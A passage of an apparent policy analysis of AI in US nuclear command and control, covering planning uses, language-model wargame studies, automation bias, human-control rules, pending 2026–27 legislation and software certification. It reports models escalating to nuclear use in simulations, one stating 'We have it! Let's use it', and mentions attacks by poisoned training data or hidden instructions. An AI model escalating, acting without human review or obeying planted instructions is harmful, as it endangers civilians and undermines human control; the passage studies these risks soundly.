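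Fast intelligence is dangerous when it is wrong. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence beneath them, citing the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. How far AI contributed to that strike is still disputed. If a similar mistake led to an attack on a nuclear base, the country attacked would have to decide within minutes whether a larger attack was coming.

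### Limits set by the companies

Commercial suppliers may soon provide some of the AI in these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. A company could in principle restrict nuclear uses in its contract, or train its model to refuse them.

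Outsiders know little about whether any company has done so. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, a Common Dreams opinion article hostile to the industry, states that the major Pentagon AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 remain secret. An opinion article is weak evidence, but if it is right, nobody outside the government and the companies can check the terms.

A contract limit would be hard to apply to most of the uses in this section. A ban on using a model to launch nuclear weapons would not cover searching maintenance records or summarising intelligence, and a ban on all nuclear work would require someone to decide whether it covered a supply report on missile parts. On a classified network, the company might also be unable to see what its model was doing. A model that refused a task in a crisis would create a problem for positive control, so the military has reason to avoid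 depending on any supplier whose limits it could discover only at that point.

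## AI in planning and in advice to the president

Software that helped to write strike options, or helped a commander to recommend one, would be much closer to a launch order than software that finds spare parts or sorts intelligence reports, even if a person made every decision. STRATCOM was developing decision-support tools for leaders in 2024, but there is no public evidence that AI prepares nuclear options today.

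### How planners prepare a nuclear option

The options in the president's black book come from plans that STRATCOM keeps up to date in peacetime. The president's written guidance sets the aims. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn it into detailed instructions, and STRATCOM's planners turn those into plans. The planners choose targets and aim points, assign weapons, and time the arrivals so that one explosion does not destroy the next warhead. They also estimate damage and civilian deaths.

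Matching weapons to targets is largely arithmetic. Planners multiply the chances that a weapon will survive until launch, work properly, get through any defences and destroy its target. With invented chances of 95%, 90%, 95% and 85%, the overall chance of success would be about 69%. A second, independent weapon would raise it to about 90%. Finding the best assignment for hundreds of targets takes a lot of computing, but the rules are known, so ordinary software can do it and engineers can check the answer.

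In a crisis the president may want an option that is not on the list, such as a strike on one base that spares the city beside it. Planners then have to find current intelligence on the target, choose a weapon, redo the estimates and send new data to the crew. This can be quick for a few weapons, but Blair noted that a large new strike would take too long.

By the time a commander briefs the president, planners have discarded nearly every possible response. An error at any earlier step could change what the president hears without anyone in the conversation noticing.

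### Where AI could enter

The most common proposal is to use AI to summarise intelligence. Agahi suggests that AI could combine many sources for officials who are short of time. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) expect language models to summarise documents, predict an adversary's moves and recommend actions. They imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. A nuclear planner could use a model in much the same way.

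The US military has already experimented with AI planning for conventional war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict.

In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) sees a use for AI in understanding how a conflict could escalate, but rejects letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. STRATCOM has been less specific. Cotton told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays). Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll counts integrating AI as part of the current modernisation.

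These proposals barely cover matching nuclear weapons to targets, though Dumbacher expects learning systems to be used somewhere in nuclear planning. A language model would be a poor replacement for a calculation whose rules are known. It could turn a president's spoken request into inputs for the existing software, but if it picked the wrong base, the result would be useless even though the software's arithmetic was correct.

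### Language models in simulated crises

In the best-known early test, Rivera and colleagues had a language model control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models of the time in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. They scored escalation by adding 60 points for a nuclear attack and subtracting two for a peaceful step.

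All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant overall de-escalation. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. One reason that version gave was "We have it! Let's use it."

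Rivera and colleagues offered the experiment as a proof of concept. Companies have since replaced all five models, and no headquarters would let one model run eight countries without human involvement. In the experiment, escalation could come suddenly and without a clear pattern, which made safeguards hard to design.

Elbaum and Panter replied by rebuilding the game with a small model, Mistral 7B, which they expected to be harder to control. Lowering the model's randomness setting cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model no longer launched nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

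The result shows that users can control some of the behaviour, at least in one small model over ten runs. It also shows that fewer than 50 words of instructions can change the advice a great deal. A planning staff would have to decide who writes those instructions. The score measures only restraint, so it cannot show whether the calmer advice would have protected the country.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. On the other actions, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing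 included the president's priorities, one of which was avoiding escalation.

The simulated discussions were also too polite, with little real disagreement, and telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A planner who used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would miss the dissent that a real meeting might produce. However, the game included no nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about advice on using them.

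In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models into a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

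In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by escalating a lesser nuclear strike or threat that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, and it rarely used nuclear weapons in them. In its eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios' stories, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the other story details.

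These games do not predict what a model would advise in a command post, because the models played leaders trying to win, some scenarios included a warning that their opportunity might not return, and no person reviewed their choices. But a president facing a missile attack would have a deadline, and a model could look much more cautious in a test without one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for advice more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, a company whose work includes military AI. Experts on the team wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered about 9,500 versions of these scenarios five times each, with the options in random order. Each time, the model recommended one action for a real country.

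In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and only one be advised to choose a nuclear option. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone would not make the advice safe.

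The country affected the models' answers more than the wording did. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The difference could reflect real differences in nuclear strategy or a stereotype in the training data, and Jensen and colleagues could not tell which. A planner who used a model to forecast North Korea's response would have the same difficulty.

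Nuclear use was far rarer here than in Payne's games, partly because the rate here is per decision and Payne's is per game. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of such games. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Payne's models were reacting to a rival that was also escalating.

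| Experiment | The model's role | Nuclear weapons available | Compared with people in the same game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Runs eight countries | Yes | No |
| Elbaum and Panter | Runs eight countries | Yes | No |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulates teams of advisers | No | Yes |
| Payne | Leads one country against a rival | Yes | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one action | Yes | No |

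None of these experiments compares models with experts on the same nuclear decision, so it is unclear whether 23% is a high rate or close to the rate for human advisers.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People with this bias may act on a wrong alert, or do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

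People have died both when crews trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had wrongly classified as a missile, killing both crew. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after the ship's crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents to argue that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias.

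Knowledge of AI seems to affect automation bias, but more knowledge does not steadily reduce it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were most likely to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

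This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey. People who choose West Point may also differ from the public before any training, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the result. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets were "probably not representative of the average military right now".

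Experiments with serving troops suggest that they distrust AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports that, in realistic simulations of lethal force, people may give an AI tool's data no weight.

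If that caution carried over to nuclear weapons, where civilian deaths would be far higher, officers might resist a machine that recommended a strike. They might also disbelieve a machine that correctly identified a reported attack as a false alarm. The Israeli and Australian experiments tested decisions about particular targets, so they cannot show how a tired general would treat a forecast of Russia's next move.

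More accurate software can lead people to check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a planning tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, one wrong recommendation gets through in every 1,000. If a new version is wrong only once in 1,000 but the reviewer stops checking, one still gets through in every 1,000.

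The reviewer's performance therefore needs testing along with the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The European Leadership Network (2026), a think tank, has tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis that includes uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A workshop prototype cannot give reliable error rates, but it resembles a command post more closely than a 12-minute survey does.

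### The case for AI advice

Software could reduce information overload in a crisis, when satellites, radars, intelligence agencies and the forces themselves would all send reports at once. It could remove duplicates, point out contradictions and put the most important facts on one page. The strongest objection is that a summary leaves out the material a reader needs to check it, and a language model may add something false. An analyst with a day to spare can check each sentence against the report behind it, but nobody could do that during a missile attack, so the case for summaries is much stronger in the weeks before one.

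Faster planning with AI could give a president a small, specific response when the prepared list offers only larger ones. It could also let planners compare the likely civilian deaths from several versions of a strike. Critics can answer that a convenient small strike may make nuclear use easier to choose. There is a parallel in conventional war, where decision-support systems expand the scale and speed of finding and attacking lawful targets (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). More options also take longer to explain, which is one reason planners keep the president's list short.

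Supporters say that faster analysis would give the president more time to think. Blair's timetable gives the warning teams about three minutes and the commander's briefing one. Software that cut both by a third would save about 80 seconds, but three extra options that took 30 seconds each to explain would use up that saving. An AI model would do little to shorten the other delays before and after the president's decision, which come from finding people, sending the order and checking codes.

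AI could help more before an attack than during one, if early warning of an enemy's preparations gave leaders time to confer, call the other government or move bombers out of danger. But a false warning could start a crisis. During an attack, riding out the strike before deciding how to respond would give the president far more time than faster analysis could, without new software, but the US might lose its missile silos.

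### The case against AI advice

An officer can ask a planner why an option is on the list and judge the answer. A language model will also give reasons, but they may not explain its choice. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might hide a real strike, yet it still forecast a lesser move.

Supporters reply that human judgement is opaque too, and that designers can make software show its sources. In the Israeli experiments, adding explanations reduced distrust of the system. That would be an improvement only if people accepted more good advice without also accepting more bad advice.

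**Models have little relevant data to learn from.** No two great powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so a model's advice rests on theory, fiction and histories of crises that ended without one. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars' focus on how conflicts escalate may have biased the models in their study towards escalation, though they did not test this.

Like AI models, human advisers have no experience of nuclear war, and they learn from many of the same books. Payne argues that models could simulate thousands of crises, which would be impractical with people. This could reveal possibilities that planners had missed, but it would not provide evidence about real nuclear war, because thousands of games played by one model repeat that model's assumptions.

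Commanders racing an adversary's AI may feel pressure to decide faster, and so use the time that software saves to act first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare, machine miscalculation and accidents among the risks that researchers have raised.

A counterargument is that a country's weapons affect this pressure more than its software does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tentatively suggests that states confident they could retaliate after a first strike are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. American submarines give the United States good reason for that confidence. Countries with more vulnerable forces may feel more pressure, and a US president would still have to deal with their decisions.

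A president could make the final decision freely and still choose only from the options a model had put forward. Jensen and colleagues tested a related problem by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models picked it in 19% of answers on escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives they gave, which the fixed list had hidden, mostly combined the listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Requiring a human decision would not stop a model from narrowing the options in this way, because the president would still make the decision.

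STRATCOM's staff already narrow the president's choice when they write the black book, as defenders of AI drafting can fairly point out. But the staff do this in peacetime, when other people can question them before anything depends on the result. Using AI to draft an option during a crisis would remove most of that review. Requiring a separate team to draft at least one option without the model would restore some of it but would take time.

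The case for using AI to help planners in peacetime is reasonably strong, because they can check its work and discard it. The case for using it to give live advice during a missile attack is weak, because it would save little time and its advice would be hardest to check then.

### The proposal for an automated response

In August 2019 two deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, went much further in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack, select a response from those chosen in advance and direct the forces. They called it an American "dead hand", after a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

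The argument has merit because an enemy who believed that killing the president quickly would prevent retaliation might be more tempted to try. Guaranteed retaliation would remove that temptation, and a president who chose the responses beforehand would have had time to think about them.

That September, Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, answered that nuclear command was the one area where a strong supporter of military AI would pause. Luke O'Brien also rejected the idea in the same magazine. The greatest danger is a false alarm. An officer might disbelieve one, as Petrov did in 1983, but an automatic system would act on it.

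The proposal also treats a short warning time as a reason to launch quickly. Submarines could still retaliate later, so the task is to ensure that someone with legal authority survives and can reach them. Improving succession arrangements, flying command posts and relay aircraft would address the fear of a sudden attack on the leadership without letting a sensor error start a war.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Russia would have more reason to automate if it doubted that its forces or leaders would survive a first strike, so American weapons that threatened them could make automation more attractive to Moscow.

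## The rules that keep humans in control of nuclear use

Automating the whole response to an attack, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would contradict every public US statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Those statements are much less clear about uses the military is more likely to adopt, such as filtering sensor data or ranking strike options. They also differ in legal force, and none is an enforceable ban.

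### What the existing texts require

The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* committed the Pentagon to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The review is executive policy that guides the officials and officers who write military directives. Congress never voted on it, a president can replace it at any time, and it does not limit the president's own authority.

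Congress adopted its own wording in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". According to the Congressional Research Service, it lists three concerns: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. Only Congress can repeal the section, because it is part of a law. But it is a statement of policy that does not forbid any particular system, and "should" is weaker than the "shall" or "may not" that lawmakers use to give orders.

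In its 2026 wording, STRATCOM promises human control over decisions critical to "advising and executing". This describes how the command itself will operate, so its commander can enforce it on the staff and a later commander can drop it. It does not apply to the Space Force engineers who buy the warning software or the intelligence agencies whose reports reach the planners.

The change from "informing" to "advising" could matter, because a satellite report informs a president but few people would say it advises one. Read literally, STRATCOM's version starts with the officers who brief the president, while the 2022 version also covers the equipment and analysis that supply the facts. "Decisions" is also narrower than "actions", because software that discards a faint signal has acted without anyone making a decision about it.

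The rewording may have been casual, since commands often paraphrase policy. But the 2026 wording, unlike the 2022 wording, would support the Pentagon if it later argued that the rule did not cover sensor software.

### Whether the 2022 wording still stands

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 wording, or to have repeated it in full. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still cited the 2022 review for the policy and mentioned no successor. As head of STRATCOM, General Cotton said the command would keep a human in the loop, and Admiral Correll has since said the same about decisions on strategic nuclear capabilities. The Pentagon has reportedly been drafting a classified nuclear strategy, which could change the wording without the public knowing.

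Current policy therefore still requires that a person decide on nuclear use. The broader promise, which covers everything critical to informing the president, probably remains in place on paper. This administration has not clearly endorsed it in public, so outsiders should be cautious about relying on it.

### Three cases the wording leaves open

The effect of a human-in-the-loop rule depends on which actions count as critical and what the person in the loop can see, but the public texts specify neither.

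Software could remove background from infrared images before an officer looks at them. In an invented example, it rejects 999,990 of a million bright spots a day and shows the officer the other ten. The officer can question all ten, so a person is in the loop for every alarm but not for the rejections. The officer may catch a false alarm caused by sunlight on a cloud, as Petrov did, but won't see a real missile that the software has rejected. The rule therefore protects much better against false alarms than against missed attacks.

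No officer could check every spot the filter rejects, but engineers could run a second, simpler filter on the same data or store the rejected spots for officers to review if a radar detected something. The 2022 wording gives the Pentagon a reason to require such measures, because rejecting a signal can be critical to informing the president. STRATCOM's wording probably does not, and section 1638 does not mention warning. The Federation of American Scientists says simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, though it does not name a system.

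Software that ranks strike options is easier to classify, because a ranking both informs and advises, but almost any way of using it would comply with the rule. Suppose the software scores 40 options and a staff officer shows the president the top three. The president still chooses, so a person has made the decision, even if nobody read the other 37. A stronger rule would require a person to review the discarded options, or at least to set and test the scoring criteria. Automation bias makes simple human approval an even weaker safeguard. Section 1638's requirement for human action would not help, because it applies only after the president has decided.

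Section 1638 names only one case, checking whether an order is authentic. Crews now do this by comparing codes. Ordinary software can also compare codes exactly, so there is little reason to use a learning system for that step. Officers might be more tempted to use one where the evidence is uncertain, for example to help judge whether a voice on the line is the president's or whether odd message traffic means an intruder is in the network.

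Such software would sometimes accept a false order, which is a failure of negative control, and sometimes reject a genuine one, which is a failure of positive control. Human-in-the-loop rules mostly address the first danger. If the crew turn their keys because the software reported a valid order, they have taken the positive action that section 1638 calls for, but they have relied on the software for the most important question, whether the order was valid. The section does not define what error rate would "compromise" a safeguard.

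| Use of software | 2022 review | STRATCOM's 2026 wording | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensor data | Covered if the filtering is critical | Probably not covered | Not mentioned |
| Ranking options | Covered, but a human choice at the end may be enough | Covered, with the same gap | Probably not covered |
| Checking that an order is authentic | Covered as part of executing | Covered as part of executing | Named, but with no standard to meet |

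### What other nuclear powers have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement between the two countries. It is not a treaty, and neither side can verify that the other is keeping to it. It covers only the decision itself, so all three kinds of software above would be consistent with it. Because it is a political statement, it also carries less weight now that Biden has left office. It still gives diplomats agreed wording to start from.

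In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. If Washington narrowed its own policy to "advising", it would fall short of that promise.

Russia had not publicly made a matching pledge when a US State Department official urged Moscow and Beijing to do so in May 2024. It also inherited the Soviet "dead hand" system, which former insiders have described as partly automatic, with duty officers taking the last step.

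### Attempts to write a ban into law

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was the only Republican. The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of autonomous weapons without meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets. It did not become law. A spending ban is stronger than a policy statement because officials who violate it break the law and auditors can trace the money.

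Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. Section 6 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to carry out a launch or detonation. The ban has no exception for systems under human control.

The bill would also require written approval for each "high-consequence" use of AI, either from an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to complete realistic testing and a legal review, document how the system can fail, and arrange a fallback. It would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational use of each category.

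Parts of the bill are unclear. It lists nuclear target selection among the uses that need approval, but also bans it outright. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but its list of categories that the Pentagon must designate does not, so a defense secretary could argue that the warning filter needs no special approval.

It is also unclear whether Gillibrand's bill would let AI rank strike options. The bill would allow AI to support "prioritization" and "recommendations", as long as the software did not replace accountable human judgement. A ranked list is a recommendation, but each option on it contains targets. The ranking would probably be legal if people wrote all the options, but probably not if the software also proposed the aim points.

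The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, Senate Bill 4784, has a narrower ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not ban AI in nuclear targeting.

| Proposal | Launch | Choosing nuclear targets |
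|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No federal money for systems without meaningful human control | Same limit |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | AI banned | AI banned |
| Senate committee's 2027 bill | AI banned from the decision | No ban |

The committee's ban would turn the least disputed part of current policy into law. A future administration would have to persuade Congress to change the law before building an automated response. The Pentagon would give up little, because no current official has publicly asked for such a system. The ban would barely affect the filtering, ranking and authentication software, because a president who relied on all three would still make the decision.

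### Autonomous weapons and incident reports in the 2027 bills

The committee's rules for conventional weapons are more detailed. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define the phrase. The bill would also require that people can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

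This is partly a compromise. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work against adversaries who adapt, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

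The Senate bill would also set up a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording. The false alarms of 1980, for example, led engineers to fix the warning equipment. The repository would be less useful for nuclear command if secrecy kept incidents there from being recorded.

The House bill has a similar programme, which MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes as a way to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems from development to operation. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. Neither MeriTalk's account nor the draft's list of AI sections mentions a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions.

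Gillibrand's bill sets more specific deadlines, but for companies that supply advanced AI models. They would have 72 hours to report a stolen model, a foreign attempt to access one, or tampering with its training data. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. These rules would matter for nuclear command if commercial models reached the networks that planners use, because without them the military could learn of a flaw long after the company did.

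### The 2027 act in early December 2026

Congress has not settled the final text. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Güngör, *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*, 2026). Three weeks earlier it had voted 224 to 198 against the rules for debating the bill (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July.

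By November, negotiators were working on a joint version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. In early December, twelve senators were still asking leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

Incident reporting is more likely to survive than the nuclear launch ban, because both chambers have proposed it. The ban seems to be only in the Senate text, so negotiators could drop it without either party voting against it. Disputes over total spending and the war with Iran are more likely than either provision to decide whether the act passes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain and politically complicated.

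Both bills will lapse if Congress does not finish before the new members take their seats on 3 January. That might not hurt the AI provisions. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

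### Certifying software that learns

Nuclear surety, the Pentagon's term for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, is meant to ensure that the equipment works, which even a strict rule about who decides would not do. Its standards require positive measures to stop an accident from causing a nuclear explosion, to prevent unauthorised or inadvertent arming and launch, and to keep weapons physically secure. Before a new aircraft, launch system or critical piece of software can work with nuclear weapons, the military must certify that it meets the standards that apply to it. The military may have to certify it again after a later change.

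The Air Force uses a team independent of the developer to check its most critical software for ways the code could cause or permit an unauthorised launch. The team can trace each instruction in rule-based software to a written requirement, but a learned model has no such instructions, so the team has to rely mostly on tests.

The Pentagon has long required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. Engineers meet this standard by combining separate safeguards whose failure rates they can measure. Three independent devices that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion. A single learned model does not divide into independent parts like this. By the arithmetic used earlier for warning software, testers would need about three billion trials without an error to show that its error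 rate was below one in a billion. Command software does not have to meet the warhead standard, but showing an error rate below even one in a million would take about three million error-free trials, and they would have to resemble a real attack.

Engineers can at least stop a model from learning before it enters service, so that it stays the same as the version the team tested and certified. Technicians can then check that nobody has altered the installed copy.

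A frozen filter might perform badly if Russia or China introduced a missile with an unfamiliar heat signature. Refitting the filter could change all its values at once, so the team could not review just a few altered lines, as it often can with ordinary software. Until the new version was certified, commanders would have to choose between an outdated certified model and a better uncertified one.

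The most practical solution is probably to keep the learned model away from anything that needs the strictest certification. Engineers could surround the model with ordinary software that limits what its output can do, then certify that software by the usual methods. The software might let a learned filter add an alert but never delete one, or let a voice checker prompt a second call but never reject a valid code.

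This approach protects the safeguards but gives up much of the benefit. A filter that cannot delete alerts cannot reduce false alarms, and extra alerts would distract officers when they have the least attention to spare. Blair's schedule leaves hardly any time for a second call to confirm the president's identity. The approach makes more sense for peacetime planning and network defence than for use during an attack.

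### A proposal for a risk framework

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a standard way to assess AI before it enters nuclear systems. Five bodies would write the guidance together: STRATCOM, NNSA, the Pentagon's policy office, its nuclear deterrence office, and its research agency, DARPA. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

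The tests would cover three kinds of failure. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information, using realistic and probably classified data, because public tests would reveal little about its performance in nuclear work. They would test operators under pressure to see whether the people meant to make decisions only watch the software make them. They would also attack the system, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads.

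The proposal would apply stricter oversight to systems whose failure could lead to escalation. A model of how warheads age carries less operational risk than a warning filter, although a leak from it could still reveal weapons data. This graded approach is more useful than a single human-in-the-loop rule because it would cover the filter and the ranking software whether or not a person made the final choice.

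The memo does not set an acceptable error rate for any use, which leaves the hardest question open. Its security tests would cover "known attacks", so a system could pass and still be vulnerable to a new one. STRATCOM would help write the standard, apply it and use the systems that passed, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A fellow on a six-month policy programme wrote the memo, and the Pentagon has not announced that it will adopt it.

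DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials that approves military requirements for nuclear weapons. None of its current members works mainly on AI. Full membership would probably take an act of Congress, because the law lists who sits on the council. But the council can create its own subcommittees and could give both offices a seat on one without waiting for Congress.

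## Who checks the cost, the schedule and the AI

The Nuclear Weapons Council deals mainly with warheads. The command system has its own oversight council, which shares the work with STRATCOM, an under secretary and the armed services. None of them controls both the system's requirements and its budget.

### Who is responsible for what

| Who | Part in NC3 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight council | Reviews the system. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the acquisition under secretary chair it | Defence act for 2014 |
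| STRATCOM | Commands the system's operation. Its NC3 Enterprise Center coordinates the work | 2018 |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Manages the equipment programmes as one portfolio | By 2020 |
| Air Force, Space Force and Navy | Budget for, buy and maintain most of the equipment | Always |

Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, gave STRATCOM its lead role after a review in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members of Congress who negotiated the next defence act said they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making".

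Defense News (2017) reported that a new Air Force office oversaw about 70% of the Pentagon's funding for nuclear command. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on the same GAO review, said the 70% was the Air Force's share of the systems, and counted 62 components in that share. GAO found at the time that the service understood its short-term needs but had lacked the resources to study its long-term ones.

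STRATCOM can say what the nuclear forces need, but each service decides how much funding to request, weighing a bomber's radio against fighters, fuel and pay. The defense secretary's office can change those plans before the president sends the budget to Congress. STRATCOM's commander can argue at every stage but cannot move the money. This helps explain why protected satellites reached orbit years before the B-52 had terminals to use them, and why the Navy's new relay aircraft has no role in launching missiles.

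Congress put all NC3 spending into a single budget category, called a major force program, in the defence act for 2024 and required a yearly assessment of the NC3 budget. The category lets officials and Congress see the total and ask why it changed. It does not give STRATCOM control of the funds, whereas Special Operations Command controls the money in its own category and buys equipment with it.

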